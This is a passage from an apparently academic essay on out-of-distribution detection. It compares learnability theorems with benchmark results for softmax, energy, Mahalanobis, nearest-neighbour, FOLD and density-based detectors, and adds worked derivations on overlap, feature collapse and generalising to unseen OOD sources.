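Most detectors in use are built on an ordinary classifier trained to tell the ID classes apart. They compute a score from the network's outputs or internal features and flag inputs with a low score. Fang and colleagues present several of their theorems as support for detectors of this kind, including those that use the largest softmax probability or the energy score. That support is limited, because learnability means only that some algorithm can succeed, and the usual way of training a classifier may not be that algorithm.

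### Learnable problems and trained detectors

Fang and colleagues define an algorithm as any mapping from training samples to detectors in H, and learnability requires only that one such mapping succeeds. The successful algorithms in their proofs either flag as many reference points as the training sample allows or look up a detector prepared in advance. Softmax classifiers are instead trained by minimising a loss that depends only on what the network does on labelled ID data.

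A small example shows how much this matters (own derivation). Suppose two ID classes are uniform on [−2, −1] and [1, 2], and a linear classifier with outputs 2.5x and −2.5x separates them without error. Its largest softmax probability is 0.5 at x = 0, at least 0.993 on the ID data and practically 1 at x = 10. Using this probability as the detection score gives an AUC of 1 if all OOD data lie at 0, but an AUC of 0 if they all lie at 10, where the probability is higher than anywhere in the ID data. The energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the outputs, gives the same AUC in both cases.

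Both OOD points are at least 1 away from the ID data, so a nearest-neighbour detector has a guarantee for both. A larger network could also have low confidence at 10, but the training loss does not favour such a network because there are no training examples there.

The impossibility theorems cover every algorithm, so they apply to trained detectors. But they don't identify the domains on which a particular training procedure fails.

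Theorems about a trained detector's score also need assumptions about OOD data. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) introduce FOLD, a score that measures how sharply the energy function curves around an input's features. For two classes with Gaussian features and the best linear classifier, they show that the average curvature is at least as high for OOD data as for ID data if the OOD data lie, on average, no further from the decision boundary than the ID data.

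In this two-class setting, without the normalisation that FOLD adds in practice, curvature ranks inputs exactly as the largest softmax probability does, so the theorem also applies to that score (own derivation). The condition excludes cases like the point at 10. Even when the condition holds, a difference between averages does not guarantee a high AUC. Park and colleagues offer the analysis only as intuition.

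### What near and far mean in a benchmark

In the theory, OOD data are far if they lie more than a distance τ from the ID support. Benchmarks usually sort OOD data into near and far by meaning and appearance. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark framework, treats CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near OOD data for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, because all three contain photographs of objects. Its far datasets are MNIST, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), Textures and Places365 (photographs of scenes).

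Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the ID and OOD data have clearly different labels and styles. This depends on the further assumption that such differences produce a gap between the supports. The assumption is plausible for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, since CIFAR-10's colour photographs rarely look like MNIST's grey digits on a black background. However, no general rule guarantees that images with different meanings are far apart in pixel values.

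Closeness in meaning also doesn't prove overlap. Cats and leopards are similar animals, but their photographs overlap only if both have positive density in some region of images. A zero and a capital O mean different things but can look identical. The datasets can't show whether the underlying distributions overlap, because two finite collections with no image in common always have some distance between them, even if both come from the same continuous distribution (own derivation).

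One can also measure closeness with another network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses distances in CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to sort datasets into near, middle and far groups. SVHN is in the middle group for classifiers trained on CIFAR but in the far group for those trained on Tiny ImageNet. The grouping is reproducible, but it is based on distances in CLIP's features, and the theorem requires a gap in the space where the detector measures distance.

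### Near and far results

Park and colleagues compared FOLD with existing detectors on one network design, ResNet-18, averaging over three training runs. The table gives the AUC with CIFAR-10 as ID data. Only the last row is new; the other figures come from the 2023 edition of OpenOOD. "Mahalanobis" is the distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the ID features vary in each direction.

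| Detector | CIFAR-100 (near) | Tiny ImageNet (near) | MNIST (far) | SVHN (far) | Textures (far) | Places365 (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.899 | 0.889 |
| Energy | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.918 | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.897 | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.918 |
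| FOLD | 0.895 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.935 |

Every detector in the table has a higher average AUC on the far datasets than on the near ones. The difference is 0.027 for the softmax score and 0.023 for nearest neighbours (own arithmetic). This order does not hold for every pair of datasets. FOLD, for example, does slightly better on Tiny ImageNet, a near dataset, than on SVHN, a far one.

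With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the order reverses for the softmax score. Its average AUC is 0.803 on the near datasets and 0.778 on the far ones, and its lowest value, 0.761, is for MNIST. OpenMax, a detector that estimates the probability of an unknown class, averages 0.764 on the near datasets and 0.795 on the far ones (own arithmetic). Which group is easier to detect therefore depends on the detector. A simple rule based on colour and background would presumably separate MNIST from most of CIFAR-100, so the softmax score's low AUC on MNIST is probably due more to the score than to the data.

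For ImageNet, OpenOOD separates near from far datasets partly by how hard they are to detect, so the worse results on near data are partly due to how the split was made. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead used ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes that do not overlap in meaning with the 1,000 ID classes. It set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ID images. With a ResNet-50 and the softmax score, the detector also accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD, 70% of iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and 66% of Textures. These rates are in the expected order, but the detector fails on most of the far data too.

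These results do not contradict the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Let o be the area that the ID and OOD densities have in common, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. At any threshold, the share of ID data above it exceeds the share of OOD data above it by at most 1 − o. It follows that no ranking can have an AUC above

1 − o²/2

The nearest-neighbour detector's AUC of 0.897 on CIFAR-100 rules out an overlap of more than about 45%, and its 0.943 on MNIST rules out more than about 34% (own derivation). Both results are compatible with no overlap. A gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results could equally come from overlap or from a detector that handles some kinds of image badly.

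The theorems guarantee that, for suitable learners, errors on far OOD data go to zero as the training sample grows. A benchmark with a fixed training set cannot show this, so a closer test would measure those errors at increasing sample sizes.

### Overlap that the network creates

Many detectors compute their scores only from a network's features, typically the values in the layer before the class outputs. Two input distributions with disjoint supports can produce identical features, and then no score computed from those features can separate them.

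OOD detection can be learnable from the inputs but impossible from a network's features (own derivation). Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is uniform on [−1, 1] for both ID and OOD data, and its sign determines the ID class. The second lies in [0, 1] for ID data and in [2, 3] for OOD data. The supports are a distance of 1 apart, so far-OOD detection is learnable from the inputs. But a network can classify all ID data correctly from the first coordinate alone. If it discards the second, the ID and OOD features have the same distribution. Every score computed from these features has an AUC of 0.5, and the impossibility theorem for overlapping data applies to detectors that see only the features. A network cannot separate ID and OOD inputs that overlap, since any score computed from features is also a score computed from inputs.

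Li and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with classifiers trained only on ID data. A classifier has to learn features that distinguish its own classes from each other, and these may not distinguish them from anything else. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it dogs as OOD data. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely in a two-dimensional plot, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.537.

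A low AUC for one detector does not prove that the features overlap, so Li and colleagues also estimated the best that any detector could do. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do, and tested it on held-out images. They call its remaining error irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was above 5% even for a very large version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data.

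"Irreducible" is too strong a word here. In the earlier one-dimensional example with OOD data at 0, between the two classes, a linear score has an AUC of 0.5, while a nearest-neighbour score has an AUC of 1 (own derivation). A linear classifier's error therefore doesn't limit how well a non-linear detector can do. But in the experiments, the best of six existing detectors always did worse than the linear classifier, which still shows that these detectors don't use all the useful information in the features.

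Li and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to irrelevant features. They kept only the few feature directions that varied most across the combined ID and OOD data, choosing the number that worked best for the OOD data. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. This resembles the difficulty behind the compatibility condition, but it does not prove that the condition fails, because another detector might work well on all three OOD datasets.

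Li and colleagues point out that scores based on the classifier's uncertainty can also fail because they measure doubt about which ID label is right, rather than about whether any ID label is. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. The classifier is often unsure about these, and the AUC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD is only about 0.6. But classifiers were confident about many striped patterns from Textures, where every uncertainty score Li and colleagues tested did about as well as chance.

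The same thing happens with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on ID data. Thresholds on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of ID examples also accepted about 95% of examples from a similar dataset built from image captions.

More ID data does not always improve detection. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, which shrinks as the training sample grows. Li and colleagues found that such a method detected OOD data less well when given more ID data, approaching the performance of an ordinary classifier. The learners in the positive theorems improve with more data because they use it to locate the ID support, not to measure parameter uncertainty.

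### The case for feature-based detection

Li and colleagues conclude that feature-based methods measure the wrong thing, since being far from the training features is not the same as being OOD. The far-OOD theorem suggests that this criticism does not always apply. If there is a known gap between ID and OOD data in the space where the detector measures distance, then distance from the training data is the right thing to measure. But a gap between inputs may disappear in the network's features. Garov and Chaudhuri expect a gap in the features of a suitably trained network, but they state this as an observation about practice and do not derive it from the training procedure.

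Defenders of feature-based detection can reply that many of its failures come from the particular features used and can be fixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point to the Mahalanobis detector, which worked well on small datasets but was unstable on ImageNet. Later work fixed much of this instability by rescaling the features, which suggests that the principle was sound and the geometry of the raw features caused the problem.

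Other layers may also retain information that the last layer discards. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) averaged scores from several layers of CLIP, using only unlabelled ID images to choose the layers. They used ImageNet as the ID data and tested on four OOD datasets. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, one version of CLIP accepted an average of 30.7% of OOD images, compared with 42.3% when it used the last layer alone.

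In the theory, adding layers can reduce overlap but not increase it, because the combined features include everything in the last layer. But an average of several scores can still be worse than one of them. On SUN, a dataset of scene images, the share of OOD images accepted rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The method also gave little improvement for vision transformers trained only on labels, which are closer to the classifiers that Li and colleagues criticise. CLIP, by contrast, has learned from many more kinds of image and text than the ID classes provide.

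The reply therefore rebuts the claim that features cannot work, but it does not guarantee that they will. A guarantee would require a reason to expect the chosen features to separate ID data from unseen OOD data. The alternative that Li and colleagues recommend, estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution, requires the same kind of knowledge, because by Bayes' rule that probability depends on the density of the OOD data as well as that of the ID data.

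### Density models

Generative models that estimate the density of the ID data have sometimes given OOD images a higher density than ID images, so flagging low-density inputs can fail even though it seems a more direct approach. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) examines why this happens and proves that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant.

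The reason is easy to see for a fixed score (own derivation). If the OOD data are ID-like inputs that score in the top half, any continuous score has an AUC of 0.25. Excluding such data because nobody wants to flag them already assumes something about which OOD data are relevant.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that errors in the estimated density explain the observed failures more plausibly than overlap between ID and OOD data does. Even very small errors can cause such failures. Suppose the ID data are uniform on [0, 1], and a model spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over that interval and 0.1% evenly over an interval of length 0.0001 around 2 (own arithmetic). Its density is 0.999 on the ID data and 10 around 2. If the OOD data lie in the small interval, they all get a higher density than the ID data, so the AUC is 0. But only one in a thousand samples from the model would fall outside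 [0, 1], and its average log-likelihood on ID data is only 0.001 below the best possible.

This could not happen with the exact ID density. If the supports are disjoint, that density is zero on the OOD data and positive on almost all ID data, so the AUC is 1.

Li and colleagues make a different objection, which applies even when the density is exact. Suppose the ID data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data are normal with mean 2 and variance 1. Ranking by the true ID density gives an AUC of 0.855, while ranking smaller values as more likely to be ID gives 0.921 (own arithmetic). A normal model with its mean far below zero would produce the better ranking, even though it fits the ID data very badly. This example relies on overlap, since both distributions cover the whole line, whereas the failure that Zhang and colleagues describe can occur without overlap.

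Li and colleagues later found that better models of the ID data could be worse detectors. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to ImageNet features, then replaced its estimated covariances in steps with a trivial one. The fit to ID data worsened at each step, while the AUC on ImageNet-OOD rose. As models of face photographs grew larger, their fit improved, but their AUC for detecting CIFAR-10 eventually fell. A diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, failed badly on Textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

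These findings do not rule out estimation error as the explanation. The likelihood of ID test data measures the model's fit only where ID data occur, but detection also depends on the density the model assigns elsewhere (own derivation). A model can therefore assign higher likelihood to ID test data while its density estimates elsewhere get worse.

Some researchers replace density with typicality, meaning how closely an input resembles a usual sample. Li and colleagues show that this also requires choosing a statistic to compare. In a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions, nearly all samples lie at a similar distance from the origin. The origin is therefore atypical when measured by distance, but typical when measured by the average of the coordinates. The right statistic depends on the OOD data.

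### Worst cases and benchmark cases

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest two reasons why detectors often do well despite the impossibility theorems. Real data and benchmarks may have favourable properties, and detectors may be working with "average-case" samples. They leave both ideas for later work.

Averaging over domains helps only if most of the weight falls on easy ones, since the no-free-lunch bound is itself an average. For example, the earlier learner accepts everything between its smallest and largest training examples. Suppose the OOD data sit at 2 in 99 of 100 domains and in a hole too narrow to notice in the remaining one. With 999 examples and α = 0.5, the learner's average total risk is about 0.006, but its risk in the worst domain is about 0.5 (own arithmetic). The average is more useful if the 99 to 1 ratio is right, but that ratio is itself an assumption about OOD data.

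Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier provide some evidence that benchmarks have regular structure. They measured the geometry of a classifier's features on ID data, such as how tightly each class clusters, and used it to predict which detectors would be competitive. They fitted the predictor on one type of network, then applied it to another without using any OOD data for the new classifiers. With its predictions, the average shortfall against the best detector was 55–80% smaller than with the best single detector used throughout. However, they fitted the predictor to detector rankings on benchmark OOD datasets, so its success shows regularity among such datasets, not among all possible OOD data.

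Benchmarks are also easier than the problem in the theorems because of how they are built. OpenOOD's curators removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that duplicated CIFAR images, and 1,305 images from the far datasets because their content overlapped with the ID classes. This is sensible for a fair test, but it removes some of the overlap that a deployed detector might meet.

Researchers tune the settings of many detectors using OOD validation images, which the learner in the theorems does not have. Park and colleagues tuned FOLD in this way and also tested a version that uses only ID data. The ID-only version had an average AUC of 0.862 over four ID datasets, compared with 0.872 for the tuned version. The difference is small, but about as large as FOLD's lead over the nearest-neighbour detector.

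Pre-training can reveal even more about the OOD data by including them in training. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that the AUC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

Some failures occur on ordinary images, such as dogs and striped patterns, without an adversary or a contrived domain. The ranking of detectors also changes between benchmarks. In Park and colleagues' comparison of 13 existing detectors, ASH had the highest average AUC with ImageNet as ID data (0.887) and the lowest with CIFAR-10 (0.774). Fang and colleagues likewise advise, based on their theorems, against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

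### OOD sources outside the benchmark

A benchmark score estimates a detector's performance on one ID source and one OOD source. If a detector wrongly accepts 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen texture images as ID, its error rate on further images from the same collection is probably between 3.6% and 6.4% (own arithmetic). This holds whether or not OOD detection is learnable in that setting, because the detector is already fixed and the test images are a random sample.

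The estimate extends to some other sources (own derivation). The OOD error on a mixture of tested sources is the weighted average of the errors on each, so it cannot exceed the largest. If a new source produces every kind of input at most c times as often as a tested one, its error is at most c times as large. For example, if the tested error is 5% and c = 3, the error on the new source is at most 15%. But if the new source produces inputs that the tested one never does, c is infinite and there is no bound.

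A good average can hide such inputs even within a tested source. Suppose a collection has 50 equally common textures, and the AUC is 0.91 for 49 of them and 0.50 for stripes. The overall AUC is 0.902 (own arithmetic). A user whose OOD data will be all stripes cannot tell from this figure that the detector will do no better than chance.

A detector that succeeds on some OOD classes can fail on others. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra OOD class. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Testing it only on bottles and cans would have overstated its ability to detect OOD inputs.

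A broader claim is possible if the tested sources are a random sample of the sources that may occur in deployment (own derivation). With k tested sources, the probability that the next source gives a lower AUC than all of them is then at most 1/(k + 1), by the same exchangeability argument as for conformal p-values. For the six OOD datasets in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, this bound would be about 14%, and lowering it to 5% would take 19 sources. However, the benchmark's designers chose these datasets for their content and availability. A hospital has no reason to regard photographs of house numbers and textures as a random sample of the unfamiliar scans it may receive.
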